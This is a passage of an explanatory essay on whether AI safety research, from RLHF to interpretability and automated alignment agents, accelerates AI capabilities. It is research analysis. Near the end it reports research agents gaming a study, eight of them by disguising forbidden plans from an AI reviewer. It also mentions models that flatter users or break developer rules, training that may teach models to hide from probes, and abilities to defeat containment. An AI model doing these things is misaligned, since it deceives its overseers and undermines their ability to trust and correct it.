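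If alignment research advances at a steady pace, each lost week sets it back by a week, and $X$ is 1. $X$ is higher if the lost weeks would have been unusually productive, and lower if the field could make up for them by hiring.

Christiano accepts a stricter standard for building larger models in order to study their dangers sooner. People who do this are trying to advance capabilities, so they probably advance them more. They could also wait until others have built the models and do the same safety research then. Researchers who avoided all spillover indefinitely would never do some of that research.

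### Research that cannot be hurried

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about alignment, rejects the argument that research is good on balance if it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks this argument ignores the difference between work that many people can do at once and work that takes a long time no matter how many people work on it.

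In his simplified model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of these can be split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, he suggests, 1,800 people would take ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years are four problems that each need 25 years of sequential work. Four people or small groups can work on the problems in parallel, but nobody can solve any of them in less than 25 years.

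Now suppose that AGI is 26 years away, so the slow problems will be solved with a year to spare. If a project does nine-tenths of the research by completing all 900 person-years of the divisible work, but also brings AGI two years closer, it causes the failure, because AGI arrives after 24 years, one year before the slow problems are solved.

Soares thinks theory is the clearest case of slow work, because a field may need a new generation of researchers to discard the concepts its founders started with. Observing how existing models behave is much easier to divide among researchers. RLHF research is mostly this kind of observation, so in his model it uses up time, which is scarce, to get more of the research that can be divided, which is plentiful.

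The example is stark partly because Soares chose 26 years. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were 15 years away, the slow problems would go unsolved in any case. If AGI is instead equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now, the chance of having the 25 years is 62.5 percent. Bringing AGI two years closer lowers that chance to 57.5 percent, and bringing it eight weeks closer lowers it by about 0.4 percentage points. A project that brings AGI eight weeks closer is still worth doing if it raises the chance of success by more than that in some other way. With uncertainty added, Soares's model becomes a version of Christiano's formula in which $X$ is probably large.

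Several readers questioned whether alignment needs such long chains of theory. If a practical craft is good enough for systems somewhat smarter than people, those systems could help align the next ones, and most of the work could be divided. Others noted that building AGI may also have slow and divisible parts, so alignment research that speeds up only the divisible part may not bring AGI closer. One reader asked Soares to estimate how much harm such research does, since nearly everything people do affects timelines a little. These objections don't refute his distinction, but they make it hard to apply without already knowing what kind of research alignment requires.

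### Correlating safety with capability

Hendrycks co-authored a study that made some of the measurements his rule requires. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely results on popular safety tests follow general capability. The title refers to the practice of presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined the 12 scores into one with *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most. This single number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the models. The researchers then ranked the models by this number and by each safety test, and calculated the *Spearman correlation* between the rankings. It is 100 percent if two rankings are identical, zero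 if they are unrelated and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other. A higher score always means a safer model in these results:

| Test | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
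| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

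For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation with one another of 67.5 percent. About half the safety tests correlated highly with capability.

Tests of *calibration*, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, show how this can happen. One common measure, the Brier score, penalises a model that gives its answers with confidence $c$ and is right a fraction $p$ of the time by

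$$(p - c)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The first term measures calibration. The second depends only on how often the model is right, and for a model that is right more than half the time, it shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and each reports that confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term gives them penalties of 0.09 and 0.24. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure without the second term had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

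A high correlation between safety scores and capability is good evidence that a company could raise its safety score by building a more capable model, so the score alone does not show that the company did anything specifically for safety. It also suggests that the problem being measured will shrink as models improve. Ren and colleagues therefore want safety researchers to focus on problems that persist or get worse, such as sycophancy.

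But the correlation does not show that capability caused the improvement. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post summarising the study, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. The two could rise together even if neither affected the other. A co-author of the study agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for later models, and described them as a practical starting point.

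The correlation also can't show what a particular technique does. Ren and colleagues conclude from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena that tests of alignment with human preferences largely measure capability. Yet OpenAI's raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 a hundred times its size, even though the larger model was better at reasoning. Across many models, the more capable ones are usually more popular, but training can make one model far more popular without making it much smarter. The study is stronger evidence against treating popularity as proof of safety than it is against RLHF.

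Later work suggests caution about the figures themselves. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on recognising unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge when safe and unsafe records counted equally, but 0.16 when the score counted only how many safe records a model recognised. The second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models. By the test's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five models.

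Tests meant to measure the same thing may not agree either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that capability tests with the same label rank models consistently, while safety tests with the same label do not. The paper acknowledges that many safety concepts may have several dimensions. Some progress on safety does seem separable from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability more than improvements in general capability would predict. But a researcher who has to show that a method improves safety more than capability can often get the desired result by choosing the test.

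### Wanting the spillover

Hendrycks has said that if some kind of safety research became the best way to improve capabilities, many other researchers would take it up and safety researchers should move on. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, from AE Studio, gives nearly the opposite advice and would count that outcome as success. The best case it imagines is a technique that eliminates the risk of extinction and improves AI so much that nobody could compete without it.

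Besides RLHF, AE Studio cites the practice of rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning instead of only the final answer. It credits this method with making OpenAI's o1 four times better at a demanding test of resistance to jailbreaks. It also hopes to design systems that give weight to other people's interests in every decision. Elsewhere it compares alignment to solar power, which cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than 30 cents, because governments and companies kept investing while it was still uneconomic.

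In a survey of alignment researchers, about 65 percent disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. Hendrycks could agree that the two are compatible, since he objects only to safety researchers doing both at once.

One reader argued that a technique can improve capabilities and still carry an alignment tax. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company can spend $10 million on an alignment method that makes its product 5 percent more useful, or on a larger model that makes it 8 percent more useful. Choosing the alignment method improves the product but gives up 3 percentage points of improvement. AE Studio answered that this risked becoming a dispute about definitions, and that some alignment techniques may be the cheapest way to gain certain capabilities. The reader's comparison still matters in practice, because a company will make it when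 deciding what to fund.

Another reader warned that if governments subsidised such research, companies might pass off capabilities work as safety work, and asked whether officials could tell the difference. AE Studio itself calls such safetywashing a real concern. Its strategy makes the problem harder to detect, since a large gain in capability would no longer be a warning sign.

A good argument for AE Studio's side is that burdensome safeguards can put power in the wrong hands. If only cautious companies adopt them, those companies slow down, investors move to their rivals, and the most reckless developer takes the lead. A safeguard avoids this if its benefits to the company offset the burden. A law that applies to everyone also avoids it, and one writer who made this argument preferred that remedy.

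### Risk compensation

Safety research can also fail to reduce risk because people respond to it by taking more chances. A driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. This is called *risk compensation*, and it can happen even if the research adds nothing to capabilities.

Suppose each release of a powerful AI system carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and a company is willing to make ten releases. The total risk is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6 percent. A new technique then halves the risk of each release to 0.5 percent.

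| Company's response | Releases | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| It changes nothing | 10 | 4.9% |
| It makes twice as many releases | 20 | 9.5% |
| It overestimates the technique and makes three times as many | 30 | 14.0% |

With 20 releases, the technique has not reduced the total risk, although the public gets whatever good the extra systems do. With 30, the world is in more danger than before. The company could have chosen 30 in good faith. If it believed that the technique had cut the risk of each release to a third, it would have expected 30 releases to be no more dangerous than the original ten.

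RLHF probably had some effect of this kind, since it made chatbots presentable enough to release. But the risk that critics care about came from the race that followed, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have weighed that race against the product's better behaviour.

Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that safety work will create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy models earlier. They replied that many companies had no credible safety effort at all, so complacency was a problem for later. The objection relies on risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when you feel safer. If that were enough reason to reject safety work, it would also be enough to reject seat belts. The strength of the objection depends on how much more risk developers take in response, and they are most likely to overreact to a technique that fixes only the faults they can see.

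### Who will use the results

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks no field of technical research is safe in itself. An AI that obeys its user can help that user build a dangerous AI. Tools for understanding a model's inner workings help developers improve it faster. A truthful AI will answer a weapon designer truthfully. Critch argues that advances in alignment almost always shorten timelines, because companies immediately use any new way of making AI do what they want. A commenter on *The case for stopping AI safety research* wrote that "Alignment IS capabilities research".

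Critch advises researchers to work out who will receive an idea and what they will do with it, rather than to stop such research altogether. Shorter timelines can sometimes make the world safer, for instance by using up an overhang of computing power before a more dangerous system can exploit it, and Critch was pleased that OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public so quickly. Critch admits to having no simple test for judging where an idea will lead. Researchers who want reassurance that a whole field is harmless will not get it, and may be too ready to believe anyone who offers it.

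If the effect of research depends on who uses it, researchers might limit who hears about it. Soares wants people in every branch of alignment to be careful about publishing results that could shorten AI timelines. An unusual idea will probably come to nothing, but if it works it could save other people years, because nobody else was close to it. A mainstream idea is more likely to speed up AI, but only a little, since someone else would have had it within months or years. One of his readers thought that people who worry about AI risk could hardly collaborate on anything if they could not agree on a norm against advancing capabilities.

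In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano calls it "unrealistic and deeply unstable" to hope that nobody will use RLHF because nobody has thought of it. If the method has special dangers, he expects people to avoid them by understanding it.

Keeping RLHF secret would have had mixed results. It could not have prevented ChatGPT, because OpenAI both developed the method for language models and made ChatGPT. It also would not have kept the method from Anthropic, whose founders had worked on it. It might have slowed Meta and other companies that learned the method from published papers, and so reduced the number of competitors. But outside researchers would have found it harder to study how RLHF encourages flattery, and a secret demonstration could not have persuaded other researchers to work on the method's deeper problems.

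### Applying the rules in 2017

People proposed all these rules after RLHF had begun to work on language models, so it is not surprising that the rules apply to it. A harder test is what someone applying them could have concluded from the 2017 paper, which covered simulated robots and Atari games. The method had not yet worked on language, and Christiano says most machine-learning researchers he had talked to had thought it impractical.

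Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest Atari scores as a measure of general capability, so their test can be applied almost directly to training on human feedback. The result depends on the baseline. Most programs trained on human feedback did no better than programs trained on the real score, so the method passes by that comparison. It fails when the baseline is programs that had no score to learn from, because nearly all the ability of the programs trained on feedback came from that feedback. A careful follower of the rule would probably still have objected to the project, but because of the paper's stated aim of expanding what reinforcement learning could do, which was a clearer warning than the scores. The method of *Safetywashing* would not have helped, because there was no collection of general-purpose chat models to compare.

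Using Christiano's formula in 2017 would have required guesses. Suppose someone gave RLHF a 10 percent chance of becoming commercially important and expected it to speed up AI by ten weeks if it did. The expected speedup is one week, which is equivalent to losing three weeks of alignment research if $X$ is 3. Christiano, who saw RLHF as the first step toward the most plausible kind of solution, would have approved easily. A pessimist who gave that kind of solution a 2 percent chance of working would have approved only if success were worth more than 150 weeks of research. The two could have reached opposite conclusions even if they agreed on every number about capabilities.

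Soares's model gives a reason for caution, since many people can experiment on existing systems at once. But nobody could have used it to predict whether this particular experiment would bring AGI closer, and most experiments don't. Someone who wanted a negative alignment tax would have been enthusiastic, and would have correctly predicted that companies would adopt the method because it was useful. But they would have had no particular reason to expect a race.

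Critch's question about who would use the results comes closest to identifying what went wrong. In 2017 the answer would have been fairly reassuring about OpenAI, then a non-profit, and less so about DeepMind, which Google owned, but by 2020 OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3.

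## How far the RLHF precedent applies to other safety research

In hindsight, RLHF spilled over so much for four reasons. It removed an obstacle to use, because customers wanted help that base models did not reliably give. It was general, because the same training improved stories, summaries and answers to questions. OpenAI published it, so Meta and others could copy it. Finally, OpenAI's alignment researchers worked beside the people selling GPT-3, and some of those researchers later applied the method to products.

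The list proves little by itself, because it was drawn from one case after the event. Critics have accused at least four later kinds of safety research of speeding up AI, and those cases are a fairer test of the list.

### Interpretability and faster architectures

*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, partly hoping to catch one that only pretends to be safe. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head helps the model follow the next "Mrs" with "Dalloway". The researchers argued that this mechanism explains most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

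Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, drew on the idea to design a rival to the transformer. A transformer compares every word with all the earlier ones, a process called *attention*, so its costs grow with the square of the text's length. A *state space model* instead keeps a running summary $x_i$ and updates it with each new input $u_i$:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i$$

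The matrix $A$ sets how much of the old summary is kept, and $B$ sets how the new input is added to it. The computation required grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but these models predicted language less well. To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models a task modelled on induction heads: recalling the symbol that had followed a special marker. Attention scored 100 percent, while two existing state space models scored 36 and 7. They then built a layer called H3 that could remember what came after a marker and compare distant symbols. H3 also scored 100, and on ordinary web text it nearly matched a transformer of the same size.

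A year later, in *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made $B$ and other parts of the formula depend on the input, so that the model could keep some information and discard the rest. They wrote that they built on intuition from tasks including induction heads. Mamba generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

Interpretability researchers used to answer that no such design had improved a leading model. One researcher who had made that argument found it substantially weaker after reading the Mamba paper. It has weakened further since, because the chipmaker Nvidia now builds language models mostly from a later version of Mamba's layers, with only a few attention layers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives faster text generation as the reason. One of these models, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters.

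The spillover was real, but interpretability's share of the credit is probably small. Researchers had tested models on toy tasks for years. Fu and colleagues also used an older task, recalling which value went with which key, on which the existing state space models scored 86 and 78 and attention scored 100. Without Anthropic's work, the researchers would still have seen a gap, though a much less striking one. Processing long texts with less compute is also worth a lot of money, so other people had a strong reason to keep looking for ways to do it.

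### Interpretability as a training signal

Interpretability has since moved closer to products. *Features as Rewards* (2026), from the interpretability start-up Goodfire, trained *probes* on Google's Gemma 3 model. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and these learned to recognise when Gemma was stating something false and whether its corrections were good. Goodfire then used the probes' scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

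This is close to RLHF with a probe in place of the reward model and, like RLHF, it saves money. About 360 training steps cost $2,500, which would have paid for three to five steps with an AI judge that checked facts on the web.

Goodfire reported 58 percent fewer false claims and no loss on standard benchmarks. Only about 10 of those 58 points came from the model itself becoming less likely to make things up. The rest came from a system that flags doubtful claims as the model writes and has the model correct or withdraw them, which also keeps later sentences from building on the mistakes.

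Fewer false claims make a model both safer and easier to sell. Some of Goodfire's other work could improve preference training. Goodfire says it can predict, before training begins, which behaviours a set of human preferences will strengthen. Ai2, a research institute that publishes open models, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a model to particular training examples and tested fixes that kept the broader capability gains. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026), OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The talks are evidence of demand for Goodfire's work, though that demand seems to have come at least partly from a safety problem.

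Most critics of this work worry less about acceleration than about losing a way to audit models. If developers train a model against a probe, the model may learn to hide what the probe detects, and auditors could no longer rely on that probe. To prevent this, Goodfire ran its probes on a frozen copy of the original model, and found that they still worked on the trained model.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defended such research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Nanda expected leading companies to use the technique only for major gains, because it would be awkward to fit into their training systems. A commenter replied that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days. If the commenter is right, companies could quickly use a good result in their products, although they were already trying to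 reduce their models' false claims by other means.

### Grading each step of a model's reasoning

A model rewarded only for right answers may reach them by reasoning that nobody would approve of. Safety researchers therefore proposed *process supervision*, which rewards each step that a person judges to be sound. DeepMind researchers, including Irving, tried it on school mathematics in 2022. It produced about as many right answers as rewarding the answers alone, with far fewer reasoning mistakes.

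In 2023 an OpenAI team that included Leike and Schulman collected 800,000 human judgements of single steps in solutions to harder problems. They trained one reward model on these judgements and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of many attempts. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the model trained on final answers. The team called this a negative alignment tax.

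In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used *reasoning model*, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. The evidence that step-by-step grading led directly to o1 is weak, even though the connection seems obvious, because OpenAI has not published its full training method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its own reasoning model, R1, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. DeepSeek had tried grading steps but gave up, partly because the steps were hard to define and the model could exploit the grader.

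R1 shows that developers could build a strong reasoning model without the part of the method that safety researchers cared about. By early 2022, Google researchers with no particular safety aim had also found that models solve more problems when they write out their working. Developers would very probably have built reasoning models without the safety work. That work may have helped OpenAI build them sooner, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

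### Publishing evaluations of dangerous abilities

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. The testers connected it to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. GPT-4 did not succeed. OpenAI described the set-up in a document it published with the model on 14 March 2023.

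Sixteen days later, a developer released AutoGPT, a program that had GPT-4 pursue a goal by giving itself one task after another. In an online discussion, a defender of such evaluations suggested, without offering evidence, that this one might have inspired AutoGPT. The defender guessed that the evaluation had made a few weeks' difference at most, because users of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, were already doing similar things.

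Even a few weeks may be too high an estimate of the speedup. AutoGPT attracted enormous attention but often got stuck, and useful agents required better models. An evaluation mostly shows what a model can do, without removing the obstacles to doing more. The greater risk is that developers will train models to score well on a good published test. This matters most for abilities that are both dangerous and valuable, such as working alone for days, but companies already have strong reasons to measure those themselves.

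### Making AI better at alignment research

Some researchers want AI to do much of the alignment research. If that works, it could multiply the field's output. It also carries the greatest risk of spillover, because an AI that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too.

Suppose powerful AI would otherwise arrive in $T$ years. If AI assistants make alignment research $a$ times as fast and capabilities research $c$ times as fast, then

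$$\text{time left} = \frac{T}{c}, \qquad \text{alignment research done by then} = \frac{a}{c}\,T$$

where the second quantity is in years of work at today's speed. Say that $T$ is six. If the assistants double the speed of both kinds of research, powerful AI arrives in three years, and alignment researchers finish the same six years' worth of work as before. They have gained nothing, and anyone negotiating a treaty has lost half the time. If $a$ is 3 and $c$ is 1.5, researchers finish twelve years' worth of work in four years. The negotiators still lose two.

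#### Whether the skills can be separated

In 2026 a critic of these plans argued in an online post that $a$ and $c$ will tend to rise together. The plans usually target AI weaknesses that hold back alignment research, such as difficulty judging messy conceptual arguments and working on questions with no answer key. The critic pointed out that much the same weaknesses make AI bad at capabilities research. Training on logic puzzles has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests, and the prompt "let's think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get better answers, helped lead to reasoning models. Even a method that improved only philosophical skill could show other people how to improve other skills.

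The critic also saw a tension in the usual defence. Supporters say that companies neglect these skills, so a small group can make progress on them. When asked about spillover, they say that companies have already made all the easy gains. It is hard to maintain both claims if the skills overlap.

One researcher who works on making models better at conceptual questions replied that the skills overlap much less than the critic thinks. Teaching a model to argue about ethics in a language with a handful of living speakers, the researcher said, would hardly improve its arguments about ethics in English. The researcher had also proposed philosophy datasets to people who work on capabilities, who often answered that the material was too far from what customers ask for to help much. Another participant doubted that a model as good as a human philosopher would be much more likely to find the next major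 advance in model design.

The researcher thought a few outsiders would add little to general skills such as AI research, because companies already spend so much on making AI good at them. The researcher was more worried about abilities that would help an AI seize control but that companies have no reason to train, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to contain it. Nobody else is working on those abilities, so outsiders could make a large difference.

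Most of this reply is persuasive for data but less so for techniques. Recordings of philosophers' discussions teach a model philosophy, but a new way to train models on questions without an answer key could be useful for legal advice, business strategy and choosing research projects. The researcher conceded that techniques generalise by default, and RLHF was a technique. It was also neglected when Christiano's team took it up, so the argument that companies were already working on it would have been false in 2017.

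The critic had another objection that would hold even with no spillover. An AI that is good at alignment research is useful only if people can trust its results, and current models still flatter users and sometimes break their developers' rules. The critic argued that trust is scarcer than skill, so researchers should work on it directly. The researcher replied that current models are already aligned well enough that making them more capable helps. As an example, the researcher said Claude Opus 5.5 is much more useful for alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 was.

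#### A trial with ten known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much of the work AI can do now. They chose ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks, and small open models that showed them. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their findings. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

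The agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five public tests of the fault. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. The combined score is the geometric mean of the results on each test, which gives uneven progress a lower score than an ordinary average would. For example, a method that closed 0.5 of the gap on one test and 0.02 on another would get 0.1 instead of 0.26.

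For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers, each with a published paper on one of the faults, had up to eight hours to devise methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference.

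Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150, so the agents would not need to be better researchers for a company to justify using them.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the model Anthropic released.

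The training methods that the agents found are unlikely to spill over as RLHF did, because they seem to carry an alignment tax. All ten of the selected methods made models worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed the study's check for lost capability because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The agents that found the methods, however, would be doing capabilities research if someone replaced their sycophancy tests with programming tests. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public benchmarks can measure progress on them, and easy measurement also makes capabilities research easy to automate. The study therefore shows that AI can do the part of alignment research that most resembles capabilities research, but it is weak evidence about the conceptual work that the critic and the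 supporters were arguing over. The spillover is still probably small, because companies were automating their own research before this study and had more to gain from it.

In the trial, Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most cases involved only retraining the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but eight involved an attempt to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed it. None of the cheats became a reported result. A misleading result would be much harder to catch on questions with no benchmark.

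#### Fourteen days

Anthropic has tried to slow the use of its models for capabilities research without slowing their use for alignment research. In November 2026 it announced an experimental 14-day wait that covers capabilities research but not alignment research, so in principle alignment researchers could use each new frontier model two weeks earlier. If Anthropic finished a new model every 100 days (an invented figure), alignment researchers would have the newest model for all 100 days and capabilities researchers would have it for 86.

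That advantage is small, and it depends on someone deciding which research qualifies for the exemption. InstructGPT began as a project of OpenAI's alignment team, so under a similar rule in 2021, its developers could have claimed the exemption in good faith.

### Which cases resemble RLHF

| Research | Removed an obstacle to use? | General? | Published? | Safety and product staff together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
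| Interpretability behind new architectures | Yes, the cost of long texts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interpretability in training | Partly, false claims | Probably | Largely | Sometimes |
| Step-by-step grading | Partly, errors in reasoning | Less than it first seemed | Yes | Yes, at OpenAI |
| Evaluations of dangerous abilities | No | No | Yes | Rarely |
| AI that does alignment research | Yes, the shortage of skilled researchers | Techniques yes, philosophy data much less | Partly | Yes, at AI companies |

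AI that does alignment research has the most in common with RLHF, followed by the use of interpretability in training. Evaluations have the least in common with RLHF, and the evidence that they sped anything up is correspondingly weak.

The architecture case suggests that safety researchers' ideas can spread even when the researchers do not work near a product team. Fu and colleagues were mostly at universities, and their ideas spread through a published paper. Secrecy would offer less protection with automated research, because the companies developing it are also the ones best placed to use it to advance capabilities.
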